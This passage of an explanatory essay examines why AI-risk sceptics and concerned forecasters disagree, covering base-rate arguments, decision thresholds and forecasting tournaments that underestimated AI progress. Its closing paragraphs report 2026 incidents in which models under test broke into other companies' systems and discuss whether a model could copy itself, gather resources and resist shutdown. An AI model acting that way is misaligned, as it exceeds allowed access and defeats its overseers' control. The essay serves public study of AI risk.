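The second comparison resembles the old puzzle of estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it always has. In the simplest version of the rule, if N years of trying have all failed, the chance of success within the next k years is k / (N + k + 1). After 65 years of failure, that gives 19% for the next 15 years. After 5,000 years, it would give 0.3%. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence against success soon, because people have not been trying for long. The study's own estimate was lower than the simple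 rule's, since the rule overstates the chance of success for most new projects.

Karnofsky answers two further objections more briefly. Some people say that the world economy doesn't change that fast. He replies that growth has been steady for two centuries but accelerated over most of history before that, though he admits that the steady growth makes him sceptical of dates before 2036. Others say that AI has always been overhyped. He replies that expectations were too high between 1956 and 1973, but that few experts made such predictions for a long time afterwards.

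His is a good argument against treating one comparison as the only possible starting point, but it does less to show which comparison is right. The century and years-of-effort comparisons also concern different claims, since transformative AI might arrive in a century that turned out not to be the most important. He disclosed that four of the reports he relied on came from his own organisation.

Sceptics can reasonably reply that they are predicting that humanity's long record of survival will continue, while the concerned are predicting that it will break. It seems fair to ask the concerned for a specific account of how. That gives them a burden of production, but it doesn't establish how strong their account has to be. The record is also one-sided, because a species that had died out would not be here to cite it.

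*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses podcast debates and separates the two camps' definitions, facts, causal assumptions and moral views. It traces the dispute over existential risk mostly to causal assumptions, in particular about whether a complex system does what its designers intend or develops behaviour of its own. If that is right, each side's starting point depends on how it thinks such systems work, and better statistics about past technologies won't change that starting point much.

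A low starting probability does not settle whether to act. Several sceptics in the institute's project thought their own estimates were alarmingly high, and one wrote that a 1% risk was high. By the decision threshold, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and a concerned participant who puts it at 20% should both act if a miss is at least 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone can require extraordinary evidence to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe and still take a precaution with few downsides on quite ordinary evidence.

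### Forecasts that fell short

Some of the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked. Rosenberg and colleagues record that superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI and that neither was clearly more accurate overall. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then happened, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

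In 2025 the institute also started a standing panel of experts who answer new questions about AI at regular intervals. For one early question, members predicted what share of the panel would later say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described what had happened. The first report wrongly presented those shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A forecaster who is certain that a vote will split 55 to 45 is certain that the leading option will win, and does not give it a 55% chance. Readers objected, and the institute corrected the text.

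Forecasters continued to misjudge AI progress in 2026. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted faster progress than most, but he still expected models to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year. They had reached 94% by September. A month later the AI Futures Project, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers chose to slow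 down substantially.

People who were wrong about AI progress are not necessarily wrong about catastrophe, as the 2023 figures illustrate. The sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. Suppose that a catastrophe requires powerful AI, and that everyone becomes certain such AI is coming. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%, and the median concerned participant's from 20% to 23%. The gap between them would widen even though they agreed that powerful AI was coming.

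Forecasters also disagree about whether fast economic growth would suggest that AI is dangerous or safe. Of the 22 participants, ten thought that growth above 15% a year would make an AI catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control very capable systems.

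The errors weaken the sceptics' argument that new technology takes longer than enthusiasts expect, which would leave society time to react. So far, AI has developed faster than even most enthusiasts expected. A mathematics score does not affect the sceptics' other arguments, that AI systems have no particular reason to develop murderous goals and that killing everyone is very hard.

The sceptics said that a demonstration of dangerous behaviour in the real world would shift their view. The break-ins of 2026, when models under test entered other companies' systems, are much closer to that than any benchmark result. But they are not enough to resolve the question the two groups chose, which is whether a model can copy itself, gather resources and resist being switched off, all outside the laboratory. That question stays open until the end of 2030.
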